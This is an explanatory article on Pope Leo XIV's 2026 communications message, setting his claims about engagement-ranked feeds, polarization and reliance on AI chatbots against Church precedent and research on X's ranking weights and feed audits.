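# Engagement algorithms, polarization and AI as an "omniscient friend" in Pope Leo XIV's 2026 communications message

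## What does the message say about feeds, AI and thinking?

Pope Leo XIV issued *Preserving Human Voices and Faces* on 24 January 2026 for the Catholic Church's 60th annual World Day of Social Communications. The message is about how artificial intelligence (AI) and social media affect communication between people. In the first main section, "Do not renounce your ability to think", Leo argues that social media algorithms reward quick emotion and divide people, and that relying on AI without question can weaken the ability to think. He treats the harm from algorithms as established, but the harm from AI mostly as a risk.

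### The pope and the occasion

The cardinals elected Robert Francis Prevost as Pope Leo XIV on 8 May 2025. He comes from Chicago, is the first pope from the United States, and took a degree in mathematics before he entered the Order of St Augustine, according to *Pope Leo XIV*, a biography from the US bishops' conference (USCCB). Two days after his election, he told the cardinals that he had taken his name mainly from Leo XIII, whose encyclical *Rerum Novarum* (a long teaching letter, usually to the whole Church) dealt with the social question during the first industrial revolution (*Meeting with the College of Cardinals*, 2025). He said the Church now had to respond to "another industrial revolution" and to developments in AI that bear on human dignity, justice and labour.

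The bishops at the Second Vatican Council, which reformed Catholic life in the 1960s, asked for World Communications Day in *Inter Mirifica* (Vatican, 1963), a decree on the press, film, radio and television. They wanted every diocese to hold a day each year on which Catholics would learn their responsibilities toward these media, pray, and donate to the Church's own work in them. The first was held on 7 May 1967, and Paul VI's *Message of the Holy Father for the World Social Communications Day* (1967) introduced it as an initiative of the council. In *World Communications Day 2025*, Glatz (2025) counts 59 messages before Leo's, including early ones on television, cinema and audio cassettes. She finds that they all aim to warn of the damage that fast-changing media can do and to look for the good they can do.

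Leo's message has two dates because popes customarily publish the text around 24 January, the memorial of St Francis de Sales, patron of writers, months before World Communications Day. According to the guide *World Communications Day INFO* (2025), this gives bishops' conferences and dioceses time to prepare material for the day, which most countries keep on the Sunday before Pentecost. In 2026 that Sunday was 17 May, and Leo XIV mentioned in *The Pope's words at the Regina Cæli prayer* (2026) that many countries were marking it. Later that week, in his *Audience with participants in the International Conference "Preserving Human Voices and Faces"* (2026), he repeated the message's central phrase, that the challenge is "not technological, but anthropological", and spoke of an encyclical he was about to publish.

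A papal message like this one does not make church law. Popes establish or amend church law through other documents, above all apostolic constitutions, according to Church Life Journal's *A Very Short Guide to Understanding the Scope, Purpose, and Doctrinal Weight*. The Catholic broadcaster EWTN ranks papal documents by weight and puts messages in the last category, along with homilies and speeches. Messages still have moral force. EWTN quotes the Second Vatican Council on the "religious submission of mind and will" that Catholics owe a pope's teaching even when he is not speaking infallibly, and the council named the character of a document as one sign of what the pope intends. Much of the passage on thinking is not doctrine. For example, whether a ranking algorithm makes people dislike their opponents is an empirical question, and a Catholic who doubts that it does is disagreeing with an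 interpretation of the evidence.

### Feeds, engagement, polarization and language models

A feed is the stream of posts that a platform such as Facebook or X shows a user. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which grew out of a workshop of platform staff and academics, defines engagement as a user's action on an item, such as a click, a like or a comment, and includes time spent looking or watching. An algorithm "designed to maximize engagement", in Leo's phrase, estimates how likely a user is to engage with each available post and puts the likeliest ones at the top. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of ranking as the backbone of the platforms, though operators also use other signals. Engagement does not necessarily mean approval, since it includes furious replies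 and long looks at posts the user would rather not have seen.

Leo writes of "social polarization" without defining it. Researchers distinguish two possible meanings. People can move further apart in their views on issues such as taxes or immigration, or they can come to dislike and distrust the other side, however far apart their opinions are. The second is called affective polarization. Stray and colleagues describe it as strong loyalty to one's own group combined with hostility toward the other, and they distinguish it from ordinary political disagreement, which democracies need. Researchers usually measure it with the feeling thermometer, a survey question on which people rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm), and calculate the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party. Affective polarization is probably closest to what Leo means, since he speaks of bubbles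 of outrage, which suggests hostility more than disagreement over policy.

The other half of the passage concerns large language models, AI systems that developers train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and then train further to answer questions and assist. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. Leo names them only in the next part of the message, on simulated relationships, but his phrase "artificial statistical compilations" plainly describes their output. Feeds also depend on machine learning, so engineers would call them AI too, but Leo uses "algorithms" for the systems that sort posts and "artificial intelligence" for those that talk, advise and compose.

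### The argument, paragraph by paragraph

Leo opens with feeds, writing that there "has long been abundant evidence" that algorithms built to maximize engagement, which is profitable for the platforms, "reward quick emotions" and penalize responses that take more time, such as the effort to understand and reflect. He adds that by grouping people into "bubbles of easy consensus and easy outrage", the algorithms weaken the ability to listen and think critically, and increase polarization.

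Leo states all of this as fact, but he mentions evidence only for the claim about emotion and reflection, not for the effects on thinking and polarization. He attributes those effects to bubbles, whose existence he takes for granted in the phrase "By grouping people". This is the weakest step in the paragraph. If most feeds turn out to contain plenty from the other side, his explanation of how engagement leads to polarization fails. Feeds might still polarize people in another way, for instance by showing them the most infuriating things their opponents have posted.

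In the second paragraph, Leo objects to a "naive and unquestioning reliance" on AI, rather than to AI use in general. He describes people treating it as an omniscient "friend", a source of all knowledge, an archive of every memory and an "oracle" for every kind of advice. He assumes that people rely on AI in this way but doesn't estimate how many do. He is more cautious about the effect, saying only that "all of this", which includes the feeds as well as the chatbots, "can further erode" the ability to think analytically and creatively, to understand meaning and to distinguish syntax (how words are arranged) from semantics (what they mean). For example, a chatbot's answer can be well written and still be false. The word "further" implies that the erosion has already begun.

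Leo grants that AI can help with communication tasks, but says that people who choose to avoid the effort of thinking and settle for statistical compilations endanger their cognitive, emotional and communication skills "in the long run". This claim doesn't apply to someone who uses a chatbot every day and still thinks hard. It also concerns effects over years, and chatbots came into wide use only at the end of 2022, so short experiments can test it only indirectly.

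Leo then turns from the single user to culture. He writes that AI systems have increasingly taken control of the production of texts, music and videos, and that much of the human creative industry may be replaced by the label "Powered by AI". People would become "passive consumers of unthought thoughts". Meanwhile, the masterpieces of music, art and literature are reduced to "mere training grounds for machines", a reference to developers training models on existing human work.

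In the last paragraph, Leo is less concerned with what machines will be able to do than with what people will be able to do if they grow "in humanity and knowledge" and use such tools wisely. He writes that people have always wanted the fruits of knowledge without the work, but that surrendering their mental capacities and imagination to machines would mean burying their talents. The image comes from a parable in the Gospel of Matthew, in which a master entrusts sums of money, called talents, to his servants and condemns the one who buries his share and returns it unused. For Leo, the talents are abilities that people receive in order to grow in relation to God and to others. Unlike his other claims, this one could not be refuted by test scores. If researchers found that heavy chatbot users kept every skill they had, Leo could still say they had left their gifts unused, as the servant did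 when he buried the money without losing any of it.

Later in the message, Leo writes that the task is "not to stop digital innovation, but rather to guide it". That aim is the basis for his demands on companies, lawmakers and schools.

### Certainty and evidence

Leo mostly states the effects of feeds as fact and the effects of AI as risks. He writes that feeds "reward", "penalize", "reduce" and "increase", but he uses "can" and "threatens to" for the effects of relying on AI, and describes the creative industry as "at risk". He does report AI's growing share in cultural production and the use of masterpieces as training material as present fact. His caution about AI looks deliberate because the Vatican had made a stronger claim when it announced the theme in September 2025. The Dicastery for Communication's *Theme for the 60th World Day of Social Communications 2026* (2025) states that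 "Overreliance on AI weakens critical thinking and creative skills". Four months later the pope wrote only about what such reliance can do, and it is fair to hold him to that weaker claim.

Leo cites no source for the "abundant evidence" he mentions, and the message names no study, researcher or platform. Its only footnote, to *On the Making of Man* by the fourth-century bishop St Gregory of Nyssa, supports a sentence in the introduction about the reflection of divine love in the human face. Readers do not expect a bibliography in a pastoral message, but "abundant evidence" is an appeal to research, and they cannot tell whether Leo meant controlled experiments or leaked company documents, or which platforms and years he had in mind. Anyone who wants to check his claims has to compare each one with the research separately.

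### Where the English departs from the Italian

The Vatican's bulletin of 24 January gives the Italian text as the original, followed by French, English, German and Polish translations. The English differs in several places from the Vatican's Italian text, *Custodire voci e volti umani* (2026), and some of these differences change the claims one would have to prove.

The most consequential difference between the English and Italian texts is in the sentence that moves from feeds to AI. In English, the effect of the feeds "is further exacerbated" by naive reliance on AI. The Italian is "A questo si è aggiunto poi", literally "to this has then been added". The French, German and Polish translations also use a verb of adding, as does Catholic News Service's own translation in *Let communication be conducted by real human beings, not AI, pope says* (2026). The English implies that reliance on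 chatbots worsens what the feeds do, including polarization, while the Italian presents it as a second problem that came after the first. The Italian then links the two by saying that "all this" can further wear down the capacity to think, but that is a claim about a possible effect on thinking, not about polarization. Evidence that chatbots leave polarization unchanged, or even lower it, would therefore count against the English sentence but not the Italian one.

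The Italian and English descriptions of bubbles differ too. "Chiudendo gruppi di persone in bolle" means closing groups of people into bubbles, where the English has "grouping people into bubbles". A feed can group people by taste and still show them a good deal from outside the group. Closing them in is a stronger charge, because it requires that they see little of what others think. The English is easier to defend, but a fair test of Leo's claim has to test the stronger Italian version. The wording also differs slightly one sentence earlier, where the algorithms penalize slower human "espressioni" (expressions) in the Italian and slower "responses" in the English. Expressions can include the posts people write as well as their reactions to other people's posts, so the Italian more naturally covers how a thoughtful post is ranked.

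In the Italian text, the AI "friend" is a "dispensatrice di ogni informazione", a dispenser of all information. In English this is translated as "a source of all knowledge", and the Polish is similar. The distinction between information and knowledge disappears in the English here, but it matters to Leo's argument because he later criticizes systems that pass off statistical probability as knowledge ("conoscenza").

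Leo also objects to products "senza paternità, senza amore", which is "without ownership or love" in the official English. "Paternità" means fatherhood and, by extension, authorship, but "ownership" makes the line sound like a point about property rights. Catholic News Service has "without authorship, without love", and the German and Polish translators also chose words for authorship. The official English itself uses "authorship" later, where Leo asks for protection of journalists' "paternità" and "proprietà", translated as "authorship and sovereign ownership". A song made by AI may well have an owner, such as the company that sells it, but Leo's complaint is that it has no author, nobody whose thought and care it came from.

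The English and Italian versions of the closing paragraph differ in two places, more in tone than in fact. In the English, "individuals have always sought" the fruits of knowledge without effort, which reads as a rather sweeping report on human behaviour. In the Italian, man "è tentato" (is tempted) to take the fruit of knowledge for himself. A person can resist a temptation, and the singular "fruit" brings the Garden of Eden to mind. The English also says that surrendering one's imagination to machines "would mean" burying one's talents, where the Italian has "significa" (means). On the Italian wording, anyone who hands over the work of imagining is already burying the talent.

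## How does the passage fit with earlier and later Church teaching?

Popes and Vatican offices had made most of the passage's points before 2026. Pope Francis, Leo's predecessor, criticized platforms for shielding like-minded people from debate and wrote that people could not look to machines for wisdom. Leo went further by blaming division on the pursuit of engagement and by saying that people who rely on AI give up the effort of thinking. In his later speeches, he has said little about emotional feeds and more about who holds power over the technology.

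### Media that divide

The bishops of the Second Vatican Council had newspapers, cinema and broadcasting in mind when they wrote *Inter Mirifica*, the 1963 decree behind World Communications Day. They advised audiences, above all the young, to use the media with moderation, to try to understand more deeply what they saw, heard and read, and to discuss it with their teachers. This advice works well enough when an editor picks the same programme for everyone and a viewer who dislikes it can switch it off, but less well for a feed that adapts to each user's past reactions in ways the user mostly cannot see. Leo did not mention moderation in January, but on 22 May he quoted the decree's advice that the young "should learn moderation and discipline" in using such technology.

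Francis came closer to Leo's criticism of feeds in his 2018 World Communications Day message, on fake news. He wrote that false stories catch people's attention by playing on stereotypes and exploiting immediate emotions such as anxiety, contempt, anger and frustration. He added that they are hard to dislodge, partly because many people spend their time online among others who think as they do. Francis used these points to explain why lies spread, whereas Leo's criticism would also apply to a feed that contained only accurate posts but favoured the most infuriating ones.

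In his 2019 message, Francis discussed social networks as communities and observed that people online too often define themselves by their opposition to those outside their group. Much of this is what researchers call affective polarization. Francis attributed it mainly to people's behavior, whereas Leo writes that algorithms group people into bubbles and does not mention that people also choose whom to follow. If experiments showed that changing the order of a feed hardly changes how users feel about their opponents, that would weaken Leo's explanation but not Francis's.

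The nearest precedent is in *Fratelli Tutti*, Francis's 2020 encyclical on fraternity. He wrote that the way many platforms work often ends up "favouring encounter between persons who think alike, shielding them from debate", and that these closed circuits help false information spread and stir up prejudice and hate. Francis had already used these sentences in *Christus Vivit*, his 2019 letter to young people, and had taken them from the final document of a 2018 bishops' meeting. He also warned of the huge economic interests at work online.

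Leo connected the two points by tracing division to the profit platforms make from engagement. He also dropped "often", so his claim is more specific than Francis's and easier to refute. *Fratelli Tutti* is an encyclical, so its older, more cautious wording has more authority than Leo's.

### Tools that replace thought

Francis devoted his 2024 World Communications Day message to AI and the "wisdom of the heart". He wrote that machines can store and correlate far more data than people can, but only people can make sense of it. He considered the word "intelligence" misleading and "machine learning" more correct. Francis and, two years later, Leo both drew on the story of Eden, but to warn against almost opposite temptations. Francis described the temptation as wanting to grasp by one's own effort what God offers as a gift, which is a form of pride, while Leo describes it as wanting the fruits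 of knowledge without the effort, which is closer to laziness.

The fullest Vatican treatment of AI before Leo's election was *Antiqua et Nova*, a note published in January 2025 by the Church's offices for doctrine and for culture and education. It warns that students who use AI extensively could lose the ability to do some things on their own, and criticizes many programs for giving answers instead of prompting students to find them. It also compares AI with the idols of the Psalms, which have mouths but cannot speak, and says AI may be more seductive because it seems to speak. Leo's "oracle" is a similar image. On division, the note says that misinformation spread through AI can fuel political polarization, but this again concerns false content, not how platforms rank posts.

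Leo drew on *Antiqua et Nova* less than six weeks after his election, in his *Message to Participants in the Second Annual Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), dated 17 June. He wrote that no generation had ever had such quick access to so much information, but that access to data "must not be confused with intelligence". His definition of intelligence, taken from the note, involves a person's "openness to the ultimate questions of life" and an orientation toward the true and the good. Under that definition, an AI system that answered every factual question correctly would still not be intelligent, so test results can neither support nor refute Leo's claim.

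In December, Leo told a Catholic foundation and an alliance of Catholic universities that the ability to access vast amounts of data is different from the ability to "derive meaning and value from it" (*Audience of the Holy Father with participants in the Conference*, 2025). He also said that people are called to share in creation as "co-workers", and should not be "merely passive consumers" of what AI generates. Seven weeks later, the January message used the phrase "passive consumers" again, this time about people who consume "unthought thoughts". His December remark that society depends on young people's ability to develop their talents also anticipates the reference to buried talents at the end of the January passage.

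In the same address Leo objected to the "paralyzing idea" that AI's development follows an inevitable path. He wanted to restore people's confidence that they can guide it, and the January message rests on the same confidence. He also named critical thinking, discernment and learning among the things AI's arrival affects, so his concern about AI's effect on thinking also predates the January message.

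In June and December, Leo XIV had mostly drawn distinctions, between data and intelligence or between data and meaning, and had raised AI's effects on the "intellectual and neurological development" of the young as a possible worry. In January he made a claim about cause and effect, that reliance on AI can wear down "our ability to think analytically and creatively", which applies to adults as well as children. Researchers can at least partly test this claim, unlike the definition he used in June. He also left out the true and the good, and the capacity for wonder he had mentioned in December, and wrote about syntax and semantics instead, which makes this version easier to follow for readers who do not share his faith.

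### After January: from feeds to power

On 22 May 2026, Leo XIV spoke to people who had attended the Vatican's conference on the message. He kept to the conference's subject, media and digital literacy, and said that the Church had to help bring it into education so that people acquire critical thinking skills. He did not mention feeds, bubbles or polarization. A secular school could teach most of what the January passage says about thinking, but this speech was more openly religious. Digital literacy, he said, "must also include an education in the truth about God and about humanity", and he wanted technology to contribute to the salvation of those who use it.

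He also returned to the subject of young people, whom the January passage does not single out. He worried about how digital technology and AI might affect children's physical and intellectual development and their spiritual wellbeing. As part of the remedy, he repeated the 1963 advice of moderation, with guidance from parents and teachers.

Three days later the Vatican published *Magnifica Humanitas*, Leo's encyclical on safeguarding the human person in the time of AI. He had signed it on 15 May, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, according to the Vatican's *Encyclical Letter "Magnifica Humanitas" of Pope Leo XIV* (2026). In a message to the United Nations' AI for Good summit, reported in the National Catholic Register's *Pope Leo XIV Tells UN*, the pope said the encyclical came out of conversations with scientists, political leaders and parents. It was also a response to troubling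 accounts of how people might misuse algorithms and to "the loss of human agency in critical areas". This is close to the worry in the January message about surrendering one's mental capacities, though losing agency can also mean that a machine makes a decision about someone who never chose to use it.

Leo warned in the encyclical that AI systems spread misinformation and prioritize conflict, according to a Reuters summary in The Express Tribune's *Pope Leo calls for AI systems that don't foster divisions* (2026). The warning about conflict resembles what he wrote in January about feeds that reward outrage, though at that time he blamed "algorithms" and not AI.

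In the encyclical, Leo also lists four things that good oversight of AI needs: strong laws, independent supervision, well-informed users and politicians who accept their responsibility. He quoted this list in August in his *Address to Participants in the Meeting of the International Catholic Legislators Network* (2026). In the January passage, by contrast, the remedy for weakened thinking depends mostly on whether individuals decide to make the effort, although Leo calls on companies and lawmakers later in that message.

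Leo XIV's emphasis had shifted by his August address. He told the legislators that people face "a subtle form of domination" when algorithms decide who is seen and who remains invisible, and when platforms shape public discourse without accountability. This complaint is separate from the one about emotion, because a platform could run a feed that made nobody angry and still decide, without answering to anyone, whose posts people see. Leo had already raised the power of a few companies in the January message, but outside the passage on thinking.

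Leo also used dependence on AI in a different sense in August. In January he meant a person's reliance on a chatbot, but he now meant poorer nations' reliance on wealthier ones for technology, which he feared could become a new vehicle for "ideological or economic colonialism", again citing the encyclical. He repeated almost unchanged his January statement that the task is to guide innovation and not to hinder it, and referred to an address Francis had given to the same network in 2021.

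In September Leo sent a short message to AI4Peace, a conference at Rome's Pontifical Lateran University. Reuters quoted him describing a world "marked by conflict and division" and asking for AI systems that "strengthen the bonds that unite the human family". The Express Tribune's headline for the Reuters story, about AI systems that "don't foster divisions", was a paraphrase. At a conference on peace, "division" probably meant war at least as much as hostility between political parties, so the message is weak evidence that he was repeating his claim about feeds, though nothing in it suggests that he had changed his mind.

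### How Catholics received the passage

Catholic News Service reported the argument in Leo's message without disputing it, quoting in full his description of AI as an omniscient "friend" and paraphrasing his warning about its effect on thinking.

Writing from Ahmedabad for the website Matters India a few days after World Communications Day, the Jesuit priest Cedric Prakash (2026) called the message "incisive" and credited Leo with highlighting some of the major challenges facing communications. He took its main point to be that communication must be human. Prakash is a sympathetic reader praising the message as a whole, and his praise doesn't help settle whether feeds polarize people or chatbots weaken their thinking.

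The Vatican's Dicastery for Communication and Dicastery for Culture and Education developed the practical side of the message. On 21 May they held a conference at the Pontifical Urbaniana University in Rome for scholars and experts in digital communication to discuss media and digital literacy, one of the remedies Leo had proposed in January.

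## How do engagement-based feeds work, and do they reward quick emotion over reflection?

An engagement-based feed ranks posts by how likely a user is to react to them, and the platform's staff decide how much each kind of reaction counts. When researchers audited Twitter in 2023, its ranking showed people angrier posts than a chronological feed would have, which supports Leo's claim that feeds reward quick emotion. Researchers have hardly tested his other claim, that feeds penalize reflection. The closest study counts every reply as a thoughtful response, although many replies are not thoughtful.

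### From a few thousand posts to thirty-five

X (called Twitter until July 2023) is the easiest platform to examine because it has published much of the code for its "For You" feed, which mixes posts from accounts the user follows with posts from strangers. X (2026) described the feed's steps in the notes to its May release. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, which explains the fuller code X released in August, adds most of the figures.

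When a user opens the feed, the system looks up whom they follow and what they have recently liked, replied to and shared. It then gathers candidate posts, drawing on recent posts from accounts they follow and posts from everyone else. To choose posts from everyone else, a machine learning model converts the user's history and each post into separate lists of numbers, then picks the posts whose lists most closely match the user's. The combined pool is a few thousand posts, according to JOPR.

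Filters then remove duplicates, posts that are too old, posts the user wrote or has already seen, and posts that come from blocked accounts or contain muted words. None of these first filters checks a post's tone or quality.

Phoenix, a neural network adapted from the Grok model of Elon Musk's company xAI, then estimates how likely the user is to take each of a series of actions on each post. The May notes list fifteen actions, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering, following the author, choosing "not interested" and reporting the post. JOPR counts about sixty predictions in the August code. Phoenix scores each post separately, so a post's score does not depend on which others are in the pool.

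The system combines the predictions into one number:

score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of each action)

Likes, replies and shares have positive weights, while blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights that lower a post's score. After some adjustments, the system sorts the posts by score and keeps the top 50. It checks those for spam, violence and the like, and about 35 reach the user.

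The adjustments to a post's score are simple. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%, so that one busy account can't fill the feed. A post from a stranger loses a quarter of its score. X says in its notes that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature", but that describes how the model estimates relevance. People at X still chose these percentages and the weights. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish forecasting how users will react from deciding how much each reaction counts, which is a judgment by the platform. If a feed rewards the wrong things, the fault could lie in the forecasts or in that judgment.

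The system then adds the user's reactions to the history that the model uses for the next request, and the company also trains its models on past reactions. If someone writes a furious reply to a post about immigration, the system becomes more likely to predict that they will reply to the next such post, which raises that post's score.

This also changes where an outsider would have to look for bias. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* notes that earlier versions of the code openly favored Musk's own posts. The institute argues that in the new version, preferences are inside the trained model, which has learned from a platform where populist and right-wing accounts win a disproportionate share of reactions with insults and emotional content. That is a plausible account of how such a model would learn, but reading the code can't confirm it. One would have to measure what people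 actually see.

### What X has published and what it withholds

Twitter first released its code on 31 March 2023. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, called it the first time a major social media platform had published its engagement formula. He noted that the formula was not in the code, because Twitter adjusted the weights so often that it had to store and publish them separately. Twitter did not release the trained models, because they are built from users' data. Outsiders could therefore learn how much a predicted reply counted, but not why a particular post had reached a particular person.

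In January 2026 Musk promised to publish X's new algorithm within a week, then again every four weeks with notes on the changes, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). X released the code on about 19 January but left out the weights, according to VentureBeat's *X open sources its algorithm* (2026). This was a serious gap because the same formula can rank the same posts in almost any order, depending on the weights. In May X added a small trained model that anyone can run, along with parts of its software for placing ads and classifying posts. It did not publish the working weights until 13 August, according to Antipov's *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026).

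In the August weights, a like is worth 0.5, a reply 5 and a report −234. Copying a post's link is worth about 20, and quoting a post or sending it in a private message about 5, according to Social Media Today. The report weight multiplies the chance that this particular viewer will report the post, not the number of reports it has received, according to JOPR. One report therefore doesn't cancel 468 likes, as people soon concluded from dividing 234 by 0.5. Reports are rare, so their weight has to be large to have any effect. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a report subtracts about as much as a 47% chance of a like adds.

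According to *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the release, X still withholds the trained numbers inside the live model, the auction that decides which ads appear, the instructions for the AI system that screens posts, and some cutoffs for how severe a problem must be. The weights that X does publish keep changing, so any statement about what X rewards needs a date. Peter Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread from about the start of December, reports that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72, and that a like has a weight of 0.708.

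### How a less popular post can come first

The weights Twitter published in 2023 are now history, but they make a good example because they were few and lopsided. PostEverywhere, a software vendor, reproduces them with Twitter's own notes as its source: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost and 13.5 for a reply. (NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* puts a reply at 27 reposts. Twitter changed the file soon after releasing it, as Narayanan mentions, which may explain the difference.)

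Suppose one of two posts will go at the top of someone's feed. The first calmly explains how the city sets its water charges, and the second says that anyone who pays the new charge is a fool. The probabilities in the table are invented.

| Reaction | 2023 weight | Explainer: chance | Explainer: points | Provocation: chance | Provocation: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 12% | 0.060 | 4% | 0.020 |
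| Repost | 1.0 | 2% | 0.020 | 1.5% | 0.015 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.5% | 0.068 | 3% | 0.405 |
| Score | | | 0.148 | | 0.440 |

The user is three times as likely to like the explainer, and more likely to repost it, but the provocation scores about three times as high and is ranked first. Almost all of its score comes from the small chance that the user will reply. A reply that the post's author answered had a weight of 75, so someone who argued with critics stood to gain even more.

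The result also depends on negative feedback, such as choosing "not interested", which had a weight of −74 in 2023. If this user has a 0.4% chance of giving negative feedback on the provocation and no chance of giving it on the explainer, the provocation's lead disappears. The formula can therefore hold back infuriating posts if people tell the platform they don't want them, but many people who dislike a post just argue with it.

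X has since narrowed the advantage of replies. Counting only likes and replies, with December's weight of 0.708 for a like and August's weight of 5 still in place for a reply, the provocation would score 0.178 and the explainer 0.110. The provocation still ranks first, but a chance of little more than one in a thousand that the user chooses "not interested" would now reverse the order. These scores use made-up probabilities. Finding out whether real feeds put angry posts first would take data on how people react to them.

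### Why engagement pays

Platforms such as X and Facebook earn most of their money by showing ads between posts. People see more ads when they scroll longer or return more often, so platforms earn more from a ranking that keeps people on them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that people in Twitter's internal experiments spent more time on the platform with engagement-based ranking than with a chronological feed. Platforms also use people's reactions to posts to better predict what they will engage with.

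Outrage can also hurt a platform's commercial interests, because many advertisers do not want their ads next to it. X's software identifies which posts are safe for brands and can rearrange the feed so that ads appear only beside those posts.

The best evidence that toxic content increases engagement comes from *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), a field experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues. They asked people to install a browser extension, which hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group for six weeks. That group spent less time on the platforms and saw fewer ads, and their own posts became less toxic. In a separate survey experiment, toxic material made people curious, and what they engaged with did not always match what was good for them.

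Because the researchers assigned people at random, the drop in use is hard to attribute to anything other than the removal of toxic posts. On this evidence, a platform that removed them would lose some business, at least at first. But the experiment tested what people do when toxic posts are removed, not whether ranking had put those posts in their feeds. "Toxic" is also narrower than Leo's "quick emotions", which would include delight.

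### What Twitter's ranking chose in 2023

Milli and colleagues tested the ranking itself. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, they recruited 806 American Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets their engagement-based feed would have shown them. At the same moment, the researchers collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about what each tweet's author seemed to feel, how the tweet made them feel, whether it was political, whether it expressed hostility toward the other side, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

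The chronological set matters because people choose whom to follow. Earlier studies had found that emotional tweets get more reactions, but a user who follows angry people will see angry tweets under any ranking. Milli and colleagues used the accounts each person followed as the baseline, so they could see what the algorithm added beyond that choice.

The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations (a unit based on how much individual tweets vary). If anger followed a bell curve, that would place the average ranked tweet above about two-thirds of the chronological ones. Sadness and anxiety rose by about half as much. Among political tweets alone, the gap in anger was 0.75 standard deviations.

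Tweets in the ranked set were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, people felt worse about the other side (by 0.17) and slightly better about their own (by 0.08). Whether such feelings last bears on polarization, which Piccardi and colleagues later tested by reordering people's X feeds.

The effect on readers' own emotions was more mixed than Leo's account suggests. Ranking increased anger, happiness, sadness and anxiety, which fits "quick emotions" rather well. Anger rose most, by 0.27 standard deviations, while happiness rose by 0.12. The researchers had expected ranking to make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, on the theory that a platform wants its users to come back in a good mood. This was the only one of their five hypotheses that failed.

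Milli and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, and their significant results remained significant after a strict correction for testing 26 outcomes. The pattern was similar when they used GPT-4, a large language model, to judge the tweets instead of the participants. They also cite a separate audit of Twitter by Bouchaud and colleagues (2023), which found more emotional content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. This evidence strongly supports the first half of Leo's claim for Twitter in early 2023.

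The finding has limits. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. Answering questions about twenty tweets is also unlike scrolling past them, and people may remember one outrageous post and forget the other nine. The comparison also changed both the order of the posts and whose posts appeared. The chronological set contained only posts from followed accounts, whereas Twitter at the time drew about half its candidates from accounts users didn't follow, according to Li and Gao. Some of the extra anger may have come from those strangers' posts rather than the ordering. Leo could fairly blame the platform in either case, but the platform would need to know which change was responsible to fix the problem.

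The audit is also nearly four years old. X has since replaced the prediction model and reduced the weight it gives replies. Mick reports that once X's software labels a post as insulting, the feed no longer recommends it to people who don't follow its author. X has also written a rule called "negativity" but has not switched it on. The rule would cut the scores of some strangers' posts by 70%, including those with more than seven reposts for every hundred likes. X's engineers evidently suspect that a high ratio of reposts to likes is a sign of a harmful post. No audit as careful as the one by Milli and colleagues has tested whether the 2026 feed is calmer.

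### What people click and what they say they want

One defence of engagement ranking is that it gives people what they want. Someone who keeps replying to political fights must in some sense prefer them, and economists call a preference inferred from behaviour in this way a revealed preference. A stated preference is what the same person says when asked. Leo's complaint about quick emotion depends on a gap between the two. If people on reflection endorsed every angry post they reacted to, the algorithm would be serving them well.

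Milli and colleagues found that participants liked the tweets in Twitter's ranked feed very slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But although Twitter's users spent more time on the ranked feed, participants liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological one, by 0.18 standard deviations.

The researchers then used the answers to build a third feed for each person from the ten tweets the person had most wanted to see, out of the twenty or so collected. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement-based one. But nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed at about the same level, which suggests that people don't mind seeing those.

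That result weakens the idea that slower judgment would fix the feed. Milli and colleagues contrast it with a Facebook study by Agan and colleagues (2023), which found the reverse for race and religion, where engagement ranking showed people more posts from their own group and ranking by stated preference showed them fewer. People may favour their own group by reflex in some settings and by considered choice in politics. The third feed may also have lacked civil posts by opponents that people would have welcomed, because it drew on only about twenty tweets, half of them picked for engagement.

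Platforms seldom know users' stated preferences, because users rarely fill in surveys or press a button to say what they don't want. X's code does have a slot for a survey at the twelfth position in the feed. Ranking posts by such answers belongs with the remedies the message asks for.

### Evidence against a simple link between emotion and reach

Evidence is inconsistent on whether emotional posts reliably draw more reactions, which would explain why engagement-based ranking favors them. Several studies had found that tweets with moral and emotional words spread further, but Milli and colleagues note that attempts to repeat the finding gave mixed results. In *Reconsidering evidence of moral contagion in online social networks*, Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) compared a model in which moral and emotional words predict how far a tweet spreads with a deliberately absurd one based on the letters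 X, Y and Z. The serious model did no better. They were criticizing the method more than the idea, because almost any feature can appear to matter in huge, noisy sets of tweets.

Li and Gao's study of about 40 million tweets on the 2024 US election also found a small role for anger. They compared how much of the response to a tweet came as replies and how much as one-click reactions. Angry or disgusted language shifted the response toward one-click reactions, but only slightly (−0.027 on their measure). A link to an unreliable website shifted it more than four times as far. This finding concerns the mix of reactions, not their number, so it does not contradict the audit by Milli and colleagues. It suggests that anger is a rather weak guide to how people respond to a political tweet.

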